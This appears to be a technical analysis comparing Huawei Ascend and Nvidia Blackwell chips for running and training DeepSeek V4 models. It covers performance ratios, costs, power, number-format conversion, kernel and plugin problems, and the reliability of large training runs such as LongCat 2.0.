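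Spreading the experts across cards requires fast links to carry tokens between them. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) describe a V4 kernel that computes while tokens move between cards. Its theoretical speed-up of 1.92 times implies that a kernel that did these one after the other would spend close to half its time on communication.

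Shan and colleagues also explain that Nvidia's 72-chip racks do so well at this because all the traffic can stay on the fast links inside the rack. B200s usually come in servers of eight, with slower links between servers. If DeepSeek tested ordinary B200 servers, the slower links may have reduced their performance, and a GB200 rack might have had a larger lead over the Ascends.

DeepSeek moved its Ascend machines from 32 to 64 cards. TecnoAndroid reports that decode output per card rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, while the wait per token fell from 5.0 to 4.7 ms. The newer software also had faster kernels, so the extra cards probably don't account for all of the gain.

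### Four Ascends to one Blackwell

In July 2026, Liang equated DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators with about 4,000 Nvidia B-series GPUs. The table compares his ratio with the others.

| Comparison | Ascend 950DTs per Blackwell |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, from specifications | 2.0 |
| Live revenue per card | 2.7 |
| Live prefill speed | 3.0 |
| Decode at 138 tokens a second for each user, from the curves | about 3.2 |
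| Cunningham's estimate for inference, against a GB300 | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Liang's rule | 4 |
| FP8 arithmetic, from specifications | 5.6 |

For V4.1-Flash, a ratio of four now looks a little pessimistic, and about three is a better estimate. In the summer, Cunningham called four a reasonable ratio for planning, though possibly a conservative one when engineers have tuned the software for Ascends. He calculated his estimate from the chips' specifications rather than measuring performance, but it is useful support because he made it months before DeepSeek published its data, and it covers V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 as well as V4-Flash.

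Liang may also have been right when he said it. DeepSeek's Ascend software has become much faster since July, and he may have allowed for failures, idle time or a mixture of older chips. Older Ascends such as the 910C need a different ratio.

The lab with 16,000 Ascends and 4,000 Blackwells would benefit if it took 3.2 Ascends, rather than four, to match one Blackwell at serving. Its Ascends could then do the serving work of 5,000 Blackwells instead of 4,000, so it would not have to take 1,000 Blackwells away from training when users' demand rose to that level. Each Blackwell it moved from serving to training would also add about 0.64 of a Blackwell's worth of training instead of 0.56, because only 3.2 Ascends would have to leave training to replace it.

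### Cost and power

A chip with 37% of the output is the better buy if it costs less than 37% as much to own and run. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek's data can't show which chip is the better buy, because DeepSeek didn't disclose what it pays for either chip or its energy and maintenance costs.

Rough figures suggest that a 950DT, with its share of the servers and network, could cost either more or less than 37% as much as a Blackwell. DePue assumed $70,000 per chip when he estimated the cost of Blackwell clusters, and 37% of that is about $26,000. Huawei's Atlas 350, a card with the cheaper 950PR, sells for 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). That would leave about $10,000 for the 950DT's more expensive memory and its share of the servers and network. Blackwells may also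 cost more than $70,000 in China, where export controls make them scarce.

Deutsche Bank estimated DeepSeek's gross margin on Ascends at 80%, according to UDN's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. If the estimate uses DeepSeek's figure of 118 yuan in revenue per card-hour, an Ascend costs about 24 yuan an hour. At that cost, the Ascend would be cheaper for serving this model only if a Blackwell cost more than about 64 yuan ($9.50) an hour. TecnoAndroid writes that DeepSeek recovers its spending on Ascends about as fast as it would on Nvidia clusters, but gives no costs to support this.

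Many Chinese labs can't buy as many Blackwells as they want, so how an Ascend compares with one matters less to them than whether it earns more than it costs. At anything close to 24 yuan an hour, it easily does.

Power is harder to judge. Shan and colleagues put the B200 at 2.17 kW per chip, including its share of server power and data-centre overhead. Huawei gives a maximum of 14.5 kW for the eight-chip Atlas 650E, or 1.8 kW per chip, and Huawei's 64-chip cabinet draws about 100 kW, or 1.6 kW per chip. At those maximums, the 2.7 Ascends that match one B200 would need between 4.2 and 4.9 kW, about twice as much power as the B200 for the same work.

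Cunningham reached a very different answer, estimating that the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300. With three Ascends doing the work of one GB300, each would have to draw a third as much power, or about 0.7 kW if a GB300 needs as much as a B200. The Atlas 350 card alone is rated at 600 W, so the estimate is possible for the chips alone but hard to believe for whole servers. However, servers rarely draw their maximum power, and without measurements from a working cluster, the true figure could be anywhere between the two estimates.

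Even at 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, powering a 1.8 kW chip costs less than 2 yuan an hour, a small fraction of the 118 yuan it brings in. Power use matters more to an operator whose site has a fixed supply of electricity. With chips that need twice the power per user, the operator can serve only about half as many people.

### How far the figures apply to other labs

DeepSeek's data cover one model, one type of machine and two hours of one afternoon, all of which DeepSeek chose. The company also depends on Huawei for supply, which gives it a reason to present Huawei's chips well. But if it had wanted only to flatter the Ascend, it could have left out the column for the competitor's chip, which shows that the Ascend earns little more than a third as much.

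DeepSeek's inference code is public, so anyone with enough Ascend 950s can measure its speed. But the release doesn't include the KV cache system, the load balancing or the software that separates prefill from decode, according to UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* and TecnoAndroid. The 97.2% cache rate depends on these components, so nobody can reproduce the revenue figures from the published code alone. TMTPost reports that DeepSeek also left out some hand-tuned code, which makes the public version up to 5% slower than its own.

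A lower cache rate would sharply cut revenue per card on both chips, since they would have to process many more tokens for each prompt. The gap between the chips would change much less, because the competitor's lead in prefill (3.0) was close to its overall lead (2.7).

It matters more that DeepSeek designs its models to suit these chips. Shan and colleagues describe V4 as partly co-designed for inference on Ascends. Its new attention methods make the KV cache about 50 times smaller for a context of a million tokens, so more users fit in the 950DT's 96 GB of memory. A model with a larger cache would fill that memory sooner, but it would also push both chips towards their memory limits, where the B200's lead is smallest. Other models therefore wouldn't necessarily do worse on Ascends relative to Blackwells.

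Software may matter as much as the model. DeepSeek has engineers who write their own kernels for both vendors' chips, which few labs can match. Its matrix multiplication library reaches 99.8% of the 950DT's theoretical 16-bit speed under some conditions, according to Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026). Nvidia's software also improves quickly. Shan and colleagues found that in about six weeks after V4's release, software alone raised the B200's output per megawatt by about 1.7 times when serving V4-Pro. The performance ratio between two chips can therefore change considerably within a few months, in either direction.

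In June 2026, Shan and colleagues said they planned to run the same benchmark on Huawei's chips, the H200 and the B200. That would be better evidence than DeepSeek's data because a third party would choose the settings. Until those results are out, the ratio of about three applies most safely to large operators serving DeepSeek's own models. DeepSeek recommends at least 128 chips to use DeepInfer efficiently, 64 for prefill and 64 for decode, so a company with a few Ascend servers can expect less from each one.

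## What it takes to move a trained model to another vendor's chips

Copying a trained model to new chips is quick. Zuo and colleagues put the time to load R1's 671 GB from cloud storage at just over five minutes. Getting the new chips to run the model correctly and fast is the hard part. DeepSeek's Ascends reached about a third of a Blackwell's output only after months of work on their software. Engineers have to deal with the model's number format, find or write kernels for its operations, divide it among the chips, and check that its answers are still good.

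### Converting the number format

The 910C doesn't support FP8, so engineers first convert R1's weights to INT8. INT8 stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, and a group of weights shares a scale. Multiplying the whole number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. The scale has to be big enough for the largest weight in the group, so one unusually large weight makes the steps between values coarser for all the others.

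Suppose a group contains the four weights in the table. The largest is 1.27, so the scale is 1.27 ÷ 127 = 0.01. The FP8 column uses E4M3, a common version of the format.

| Original weight | FP8 | INT8, one scale for all four | INT8, separate scale for the three small weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0039 | 0 | 0.0041 |
| −0.013 | −0.0137 | −0.01 | −0.0131 |
| 0.052 | 0.0508 | 0.05 | 0.052 |
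| 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

If all four weights share one scale, INT8 rounds the smallest, 0.004, to zero. Losing one such weight hardly matters, but a model may have hundreds like it in a row. If 100 of them each multiply an input of 1, they should add 0.4 to the result, but they add 0 in INT8 and 0.39 in FP8. If the three small weights have their own scale, 0.052 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.0004, INT8 does about as well as FP8 or better on all four.

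Much of the skill in conversion is therefore in choosing the scales. Zuo and colleagues describe how Huawei and SiliconFlow did this for R1. They gave each output channel of a weight matrix its own fixed scale, and each token's data a scale calculated as the token arrives. They also searched for the value of *s* that minimises

‖Q(W·s)(s⁻¹·X) − W·X‖

where W is the weights, X is the inputs and Q rounds to INT8. Multiplying the weights by *s* and the inputs by 1/*s* doesn't change the exact product, so any difference comes from rounding. They clipped extreme weights block by block and left the most sensitive parts of the model, such as some normalisation layers, in 16-bit or 32-bit formats. None of this required retraining.

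They then compared the converted R1 with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. The INT8 version scored lower on 11 and higher on 5. Its largest loss was 0.7 percentage points and its largest gain was 2.1, on a set of Chinese exam questions. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model, so the gain probably comes from chance or small differences in the test set-up. The losses are too small to distinguish from the same noise. This is good evidence that careful conversion does little harm on short questions. But the developers tested their own work, and the benchmarks don't include the long agent tasks that now make up much of DeepSeek's traffic, where errors can build up over more steps.

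The 950 series removes most of this work because it handles FP8 directly. The research firm TrendForce says the 950DT also supports a 4-bit format, MXFP4. That matters for V4 because, according to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek published V4-Pro with its experts in FP4 and its attention layers in FP8.

Owners of older Ascend chips still need an INT8 version of a model, but they can usually download one, since one team's conversion can serve everyone with the same chips. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide to running the model on the 910B and 910C, links to converted weights.

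AMD's customers have had the same problem as Huawei's. When V4-Pro came out, AMD's MI355X couldn't run the model's mixed FP4 and FP8 weights, so Shan and colleagues had to test the chip with a version entirely in FP8. This doubled the memory the experts took up and the number of bytes the chip had to read to use them.

### Missing and untested kernels

A new kind of model usually needs new kernels. V4 introduced two attention methods and a new way of passing data between layers, and a chip without kernels for them has to run slow general-purpose code. On the MI355X, each user initially got only one or two tokens a second, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers replaced the general-purpose code with tuned kernels and got FP4 working, which raised throughput on the same chip more than 100-fold in 26 days.

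Huawei was better prepared. Shan and colleagues write that its CANN and Nvidia's CUDA were the only software stacks that supported V4 on the day of its release, whereas only CUDA had supported V3 and R1 when they came out. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a longer list that also includes the chipmaker Moore Threads. The two accounts may use different standards, since "adaptation" can mean only that a model runs, as V4 technically did on the MI355X.

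Chipmakers' engineers took part in these launch-day efforts. The fullest account of an ordinary user's experience is Yu (2026), *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, ran two versions of V4-Flash on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 GB of memory. An INT8 version graded the answers of 20 other models, and a version with an added vision component answered questions about images.

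Yu used vLLM-Ascend, a plugin that replaces the Nvidia-dependent parts of vLLM, a popular open-source program that batches users' requests, manages their KV caches and calls the kernels. Yu had to make 12 changes to the plugin's source code before the models ran correctly. For example, the plugin set aside memory for V4's sparse attention only if the model was labelled text-only. The image model had a different label, so it got none of this memory and crashed on its first real prompt. The machine had started normally because start-up used dummy data that never reached the faulty code.

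Yu sorted the problems into eight classes.

| Class | What happened | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the software | Models needed 12 source patches | Reapply the patches at every start |
| Fragile ways of splitting a model | Some combinations crashed or gave wrong answers | Switch off two communication features |
| Faults inside kernels | Chip errors under heavy load killed the process | Reduce the load and restart automatically |
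| Immature graph compilation | The faster mode came with warnings of hangs and memory errors | Run operations one at a time |
| Unstable advanced features | Speculative decoding was unreliable | Switch it off |
| Low performance ceilings | Throughput peaked at about four streams of requests | Limit the number of requests |
| Poor diagnostics | Error messages rarely identified the cause | Check the service every 30 seconds from outside |
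| Fragmented software | The set-up depended on exact versions and settings | Keep every version fixed |

Some of these workarounds slow the model a lot. One is switching off speculative decoding, in which a small extra component guesses the next tokens and the main model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one by one. Zuo and colleagues found that speculative decoding raised decode throughput on 910Cs by 6% to 49%, depending on the number of users, and an operator who switches it off loses that gain.

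The chip faults happened when a kernel tried to use a memory address outside the permitted range. Yu couldn't fix them because they occurred inside Huawei's compiled code, so an external program restarted the service whenever it stopped responding.

The software also seems to limit how many requests can run at once. With six streams of requests, each stream ran about five times slower than before, and total throughput fell. Zuo and colleagues served 96 requests at once on each 910C, but they used a different model, and Huawei's own engineers tuned the system.

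Yu got both models working. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of questions about images, and 48.0% on the harder MMMU-Pro, matching or exceeding its results in the software its developers had used. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable and that most of the cost of using it is engineering work.

The study covers one machine and one early series of the plugin, version 0.13, and Yu chose difficult models. Some of the problems have probably gone away since. vLLM's current guide refers to version 0.25 and uses speculative decoding and one of the two communication features that Yu switched off. But the guide covers the text model, and Yu had trouble with that feature when using images. The plugin's *Release Notes* also list full support for V4 on the Ascend 950. A popular text model should now be easier to run than Yu's models were, but a company with an unusual model may still have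 to find its own bugs.

### Dividing the model among chips

A model as large as V4-Flash has to be spread over several chips, and the best way to divide it depends on the chips' memory and the links between them. Engineers can split the calculations within each layer among chips, put different layers on different chips, or put different experts on different chips. They can also run several copies of the whole model.

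On Yu's machine, the design of V4's attention limited the first kind of split to eight devices. The INT8 model took up about 300 GB, which fits on eight devices with 64 GB each, so Yu ran two copies. The image model used a 16-bit format and took up about 540 GB. That was too much for eight devices, so Yu put half the layers on one group of eight and half on the other.

The plugin's developers had not tested V4 with its layers divided this way, and the model gave wrong answers without any error message. V4 passes several parallel streams of data about each token from layer to layer. When the data moved from one group of devices to the other, the plugin merged the streams into one and then copied it, so all the streams became identical. Yu fixed this by sending all the streams across. To catch such mistakes, Yu recommends comparing each layer's results with those from a version known to be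 correct.

Mixture-of-experts models also need fast communication between chips. On the Ascend 910, a separate engine usually copies the data and is slow to start each transfer. Zuo and colleagues wrote combined kernels that skip this engine and write straight into other chips' memory. They also convert each token's data to INT8 before sending it, which cuts the message from 14 KB to 7.5 KB.

The kernels also save time by reserving memory in advance for the largest possible set of messages. Each 910C contains two dies, and a group of 320 dies shares the experts during decode. Each die can receive at most 96 tokens from each of the others, so it needs about 320 × 96 × 7.5 KB, or 225 MB, for incoming tokens. The results come back unconverted and need another 420 MB.

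Once engineers had rewritten the communication code for Huawei's Ascend chips, it was faster than DeepSeek's software on Nvidia's H800s. Sending tokens to the experts took 152 microseconds in Huawei's tests with 256 dies, compared with 194 on the H800s, and collecting the results took 149 microseconds instead of 360. Huawei acknowledges that the sending speed per die fell from 71 GB/s in a group of 8 to 54 GB/s in a group of 256. It also divided the model differently, putting one expert on each die, whereas DeepSeek put three on each H800.

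Yu had to switch off a similar combined kernel because it needs each token's ID to decide where to send the token, and the image model's start-up test had no token IDs. Kernels like this get much of their speed from assumptions about the model, so they are likely to fail on a model that doesn't meet those assumptions.

### Different answers from the same weights

Even when everything works, the model may not give exactly the same answers as before, because chips round as they go and different chips add numbers in different orders. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 + 1 comes to 256 if a chip adds from left to right and 258 if it adds the two 1s first. Chips usually keep their running totals in a more precise format, which makes these differences much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

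A tiny numerical difference can change a model's output when two candidate tokens are almost tied. If a model gives one token a score of 21.50 and another 21.49, a change of 0.02 can swap them. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer may differ too. This is more likely to happen in long answers. If two chips produced different tokens once in every 10,000 tokens on average, about 63% of answers 10,000 tokens long would diverge somewhere.

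Ríos and colleagues cite two papers that measured such effects. Yuan and colleagues found differences of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in answer length, partly due to the hardware (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). Pape, Evertz and Schönherr found that changing the serving software can alter results even on the same hardware (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026).

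Rounding is unlikely to explain much of the far larger gap that Epoch AI found between the companies serving GLM-4.6. Zuo and colleagues tested R1 on the same science questions, and the INT8 version on Ascends scored 71.7%, compared with 71.8% for DeepSeek's service, which used a different vendor's chips and a different number format.

Set-up mistakes can do far more damage. In one of Yu's tests, the image model scored worse when its answer was limited to four tokens, because it tended to start reasoning and run out of space. An operator that cuts off answers too early, formats prompts incorrectly or uses a broken kernel can make a good model perform badly on any chip.

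Nvidia's own software had a fault of this kind. Shan and colleagues found that a kernel in its TensorRT-LLM serving program could handle only models that represent each token with 4,096 numbers, as V4-Flash does. V4-Pro uses 7,168. A check originally stopped the program with an error message, but Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the kernel. For more than a week afterward, V4-Pro ran on the default settings without crashing but produced nonsense.

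The small differences due to rounding are harmless for most users. Chatbots usually choose among the most likely tokens partly at random, so a user can get two different answers to the same question even from one chip. An operator needs the model on the new chips to be as accurate on average, which it can test with benchmarks, but doesn't need identical text. DeepSeek has written kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, but mainly for reinforcement learning, where small differences matter more. These kernels are slower unless engineers tailor them closely to the model.

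### Early access and shared software

Huawei was ready for V4 partly because DeepSeek gave it a copy weeks before the release. According to Shan and colleagues, part of DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei chips from launch day. Huawei published benchmarks and a guide to tuning V4 the same day. AMD had no early copy and needed about a month to get good results. Early access lets the lab serve the model on a chipmaker's hardware at launch instead of using Nvidia chips while it waits, but the chipmaker still has to write the same number of kernels.

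Some of the work can also carry over from one model to the next. On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the main software libraries it had published for Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* describes the two most important. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices in BF16, FP8 and FP4, and it has the same programming interface as the Nvidia version, so programs that already use DeepGEMM need fewer changes. DeepEP-Ascend sends tokens to experts and combines the results.

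The release also included an Ascend 950 version of TileLang, the kernel language DeepSeek had already used for V3.2-Exp. A programmer writes the calculation in TileLang, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular chip, handling details such as scheduling and synchronisation. Each chipmaker has to adapt the compiler once, after which TileLang kernels can be reused on its chips, although they may still need tuning to run fast. DeepSeek says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, according to the Chinese news site DoNews.

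According to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*, Huawei published part of its compiler in August 2026, along with a version of Triton for its Ascend chips. Triton is another high-level kernel language, and AMD's engineers used it for some of the kernels that made V4-Pro faster on the MI355X, so a good Ascend version could give developers more code to reuse.

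Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe the partnership as a trade. Huawei needs a leading AI lab to prove its chips, and DeepSeek needs more computing power than it can buy. They consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. The newsletter AI Proem cautioned that running DeepSeek's V4 on Huawei chips did not mean that Huawei's CANN software had matched Nvidia's CUDA. Both could be right, because DeepSeek has far more expertise and gets far more help from Huawei than most Huawei customers do.

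### Designing the model for the chip

A lab can also avoid some of the work by choosing a model design that suits the chips it plans to use. V4's small KV cache is the best example. In some layers, V4 combines the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, and in others V4-Pro combines every 128. For a context of a million tokens, the first kind of layer holds 250,000 compressed entries and the second about 7,800, plus full entries for the most recent tokens. This saves memory and reduces the data the chip has to read for each new token.

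According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek also designed V4.1-Flash so that it could spread the model's experts over 64 cards instead of 32, to take advantage of Huawei's large linked systems.

Some commentators go further. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design*, a newsletter summarising a Chinese article that itself relied on SemiAnalysis, says that DeepSeek built V4 for Huawei's chip. Shan and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, say only that DeepSeek partly co-designed it for Ascends, and the more modest claim fits the evidence better. A smaller KV cache helps on Nvidia chips too, and V4-Pro worked on them from the first day. DeepSeek also stored V4-Pro's experts in FP4, and TecnoAndroid notes that the 950DT is not competitive at FP4 arithmetic, whereas Blackwells are good at it. (FP4 still helps the Ascend by halving the amount of data it has to read.)

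Designing a model around Huawei's Ascend chips reduces the lab's own costs, but it can make the model harder to run on other chips and may raise everyone else's costs. V4's attention needed new kernels on every vendor's chips, and vLLM's developers had to write more complicated code to manage the cache because different layers compress it by different amounts. Huawei had time to prepare for these changes, while AMD and independent developers had to deal with them after the release.

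### Who still bears the cost

DeepSeek's work is most useful to companies that run its models on Ascend 950s, because they can use its kernels unchanged if their systems are similar. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* reports that DeepGEMM-Ascend requires a 950-series chip and a recent version of CANN, and that DeepEP-Ascend also needs a particular kind of link between chips. DeepSeek ran its published benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that isn't publicly available.

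Shan and Patel found that the versions of the 950 differ in cores, memory and cache size. A kernel tuned for one version may therefore need adjusting to perform best on another.

Other labs, such as Moonshot or MiniMax, could reuse the general parts of DeepSeek's software, including its matrix multiplication and communication libraries, but would have to write kernels for any attention method of their own. MiniMax has already optimised M4 for both the 950DT and Alibaba's M890, so it must have done at least some of this work for two vendors. Labs whose models resemble DeepSeek's will have the least work left, which gives smaller companies a reason to copy its designs.

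Older Ascend chips get much less support. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, from the developers of the serving program SGLang, recommends a set-up for the 910C that runs the model in INT8 with several of the DeepGEMM and TileLang options switched off. Companies that bought 910Bs and 910Cs in large numbers can still run new models on them, but they depend on Huawei and volunteers to convert the weights and maintain separate kernels.

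Ascend kernels don't run on chips from Cambricon, Hygon or other Chinese vendors. Users of those chips can use TileLang if their chipmaker supports it, and TechRadar reports that half a dozen Chinese vendors are adopting it. The chipmaker pays to adapt the compiler, and anyone with TileLang kernels can then try them on its chips.

Huawei does some of this work for its biggest customers. TechRadar cites a report from Epoch AI that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu and Tencent to help them move training code from CUDA. Smaller customers have to rely more on public guides and their own staff. They also have fewer outside developers to ask for help, judging by GitHub stars. TechRadar counted 515 for DeepGEMM-Ascend and 8,522 for the Nvidia version.

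Yu found that changing the plugin's version could also mean redoing the patches, settings and tests. Most of this work is the same whether a company has 16 chips or 16,000, so it is much easier for a large operator to justify. If 16,000 Ascends each earned DeepSeek's off-peak figure of about 118 yuan an hour around the clock, making the software 5% faster would be worth some 2.3 million yuan a day. With 16 chips, it would be worth about 2,300 yuan a day, which might not pay for one engineer.

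## Why pre-training has been harder to move than inference

A company can start serving a model on a few Ascend machines and improve its kernels while customers use the model. DeepSeek kept speeding up its Ascend software after part of its service had moved to the chips. Pre-training can't start this gradually, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks before the lab has a model, and the slowest and least reliable of them limit the speed of the whole run.

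### How small faults become large ones

Suppose an AI chip breaks down once every five years on average. A group of 64 chips serving a model would have a breakdown about every four weeks, and only the users on that group would notice. A cluster of 50,000 chips training one model would have a breakdown about every 53 minutes, and each one would stop the whole run. If it took 20 minutes to replace the chip, load the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work, the cluster would make progress only about 72% of the time.

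Chips that are merely slow cause similar problems. If each chip has a one-in-10,000 chance of running late in any step, a group of 64 runs late in fewer than 1% of its steps, while a cluster of 50,000 runs late in more than 99%.

An unstable library also does much more harm in training than in inference. When Huawei's compiled code crashed on Yu's machine, an external program restarted the service, and a few users had to wait. In a training cluster, the same crash on one machine holds up all the others. Errors that don't crash anything can be worse. During inference, a wrong number from a chip spoils one answer, but in training it goes into the corrections that all the chips share, and every later step builds on it. Engineers may notice only when the error rate jumps, and then they have to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

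Training and inference both rely on links between chips, but training uses more of them. During inference, a group of chips can route tokens to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model within one fast-linked system. A training cluster also has to combine gradients from all its machines at every step, usually over slower links.

Pre-training also depends more on arithmetic speed, where the Ascend 950DT is furthest behind. In decode with 64 users, a chip reads a matrix of parameters and uses each one for 64 tokens, which is about 128 operations per byte read. In training, it might put 8,192 tokens through the same matrix at once, which is about 16,000 operations per byte. Reading and writing intermediate results lowers that figure, but it stays in the thousands. At that level, arithmetic speed limits both the 950DT and Nvidia's B200, so on paper the B200 should be 5.6 times as fast.

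Engineers measure how well a training cluster copes by its utilization, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that does useful work:

utilization = operations the model needs per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)

A cluster of 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 500 TFLOPS, has a utilization of 30% if it does 150,000 TFLOPS of useful work. Utilization is usually measured while the cluster is running, so it excludes time lost to breakdowns.

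### From R2 to LongCat 2.0

The best-known attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use them after the success of R1 that January. Three people cited in the report said DeepSeek ran into "persistent technical issues" when it tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascends, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). Even with Huawei engineers on site, the team couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

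SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Ascend chips were commonly criticized at the time for instability, slower links between chips and weaker software, but these complaints were not specific to the R2 run. It is unclear which stage of training failed. DeepSeek had made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, so some of the trouble with R2 may have come in post-training. The Ascend chips of early 2025 also lacked FP8 support, so DeepSeek's engineers couldn't reuse their Nvidia methods unchanged.

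Huawei's own researchers had more success. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Pangu Team, May 2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascends at 30% utilization, up from an initial 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Total throughput rose from 610,000 to 1.46 million tokens a second. Throughput per chip rose from roughly 150 to 240 tokens a second, which fits the rise in utilization.

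The team spent much of its effort keeping chips from waiting. The standard software for sending tokens to experts treated all links alike, so the team separated traffic within a server from the slower traffic between servers. It also scheduled calculations to run while data was in transit. When too many tokens went to the experts on one chip, the other chips had to wait, so the team wrote software that predicts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips.

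Memory was another problem, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. The team recalculated some of these results when the chips needed them and stored others in the servers' ordinary memory.

The researchers also chose the model's design to suit the chip. They simulated about 10,000 designs for the Ascend 910B and found that arithmetic usually limited training, while memory access limited inference. In the simulation, a design with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66 layers of the same width. The real cluster took 17.2 seconds for a forward and backward pass, compared with a predicted 15.5.

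Utilization of 30% is respectable, but Huawei's researchers had advantages that DeepSeek lacked, including a free choice of model and close access to the people who write Ascend's software. In *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei reported a further 35% relative gain in utilization on a smaller model. The same gain on Pangu Ultra MoE would raise utilization there from 30% to about 40%.

Z.ai's image generator, GLM-Image, was a much easier test of domestic chips. Training often needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights and their running records. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, so one copy would need about 256 GB, which fits in a single server with eight 64 GB chips. A lab can train many copies of such a model in parallel and use the slow links between servers only to combine corrections. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs about 25 TB, or at least 400 such chips,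 not counting the memory needed to process text.

In mid-June 2026, Shen wrote that, as far as anyone knew, no lab had pre-trained one of China's top models on domestic chips. LongCat 2.0, which Meituan announced the same month, comes closest to an exception. It reportedly used at least 50,000 domestic accelerators.

The claim is plausible for a run of about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham assumes chips like Huawei's 910B, 30% utilization (the figure for Pangu), and training that made progress between 40% and 75% of the time. His central estimate is 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips.

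That works out to roughly 70 TFLOPS of useful work per chip. Nvidia reached about 1,648 TFLOPS per chip when it trained DeepSeek's V3 design on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, according to a newsletter article, *NVIDIA Trains 671B-Parameter MoE Model Across 8,192 GPUs*. At that speed, those 8,192 GPUs could do LongCat's 10²⁵ operations in about nine days without hardware failures or other interruptions.

Meituan made up for weak chips partly with engineering. It linked as many as 48 machines into each "superpod", which it says raised pre-training throughput by about 30%, and it divided the work among the chips in six different ways. Meituan named the chips' small memory as the main bottleneck.

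Meituan has not published most of the figures an outsider would need to judge how efficient its LongCat-2.0 training run was. The model card on Hugging Face mentions "AI ASIC superpods" but does not give the vendor, number of chips, duration or utilization. Cunningham notes that the failure rate and the time lost to saving and reloading copies of the model are also missing. The card puts pre-training at "millions of accelerator-days". On 50,000 chips, that could describe a run of 40 days or one of 100 days, and in the longer run the chips would have done less than half as much useful work per day.

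Meituan says it never had to restore an earlier copy of the model because of a training failure. It used software to detect random memory errors, and calculations that give the same result every time, which makes faulty chips easier to find. If this is right, Meituan solved many of the reliability problems that DeepSeek reportedly could not overcome a year earlier.

LongCat is a good model but was not among the best even when it came out. In Meituan's own tests it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, just ahead of the 58.6% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 but well behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%. Cunningham writes that third-party benchmarks put it near smaller models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The same training run would produce much the same model on any hardware, so the chips did not directly cause the weaker results, but a lab with slow chips can do fewer experiments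 before the final run.

### Eight to ten Ascends to one GB300

Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs. By his estimate, a training run the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about five days on 50,000 GB300s and about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs.

Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used for K3, so Cunningham borrows LongCat's 35 trillion tokens. With 104 billion active parameters, he puts the total at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The rest is division:

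days = total operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilization × share of time making progress × 86,400)

His range for the Ascends is 33 to 146 days. The table reproduces this range using a peak speed of 500 TFLOPS, roughly the 950DT's rating for 16-bit numbers. Its combinations of utilization and productive time are reconstructed, but they match his results closely.

| Utilization | Time making progress | Useful TFLOPS per chip | Days on 50,000 chips |
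|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 75% | 169 | 33 |
| 30% | 75% | 113 | 49 |
| 30% | 40% | 60 | 93 |
| 19% | 40% | 38 | 146 |

The 49-day figure therefore seems to combine Huawei's tuned result with the best case for reliability. Huawei got 30% on 6,000 chips of an older type, and a cluster eight times as large would have more breakdowns and more communication between chips. Cunningham also assumes that training time falls in proportion to the number of chips, so that the run takes 27,000 chips for 90 days or 81,000 for 30 days, though larger clusters usually lose some efficiency.

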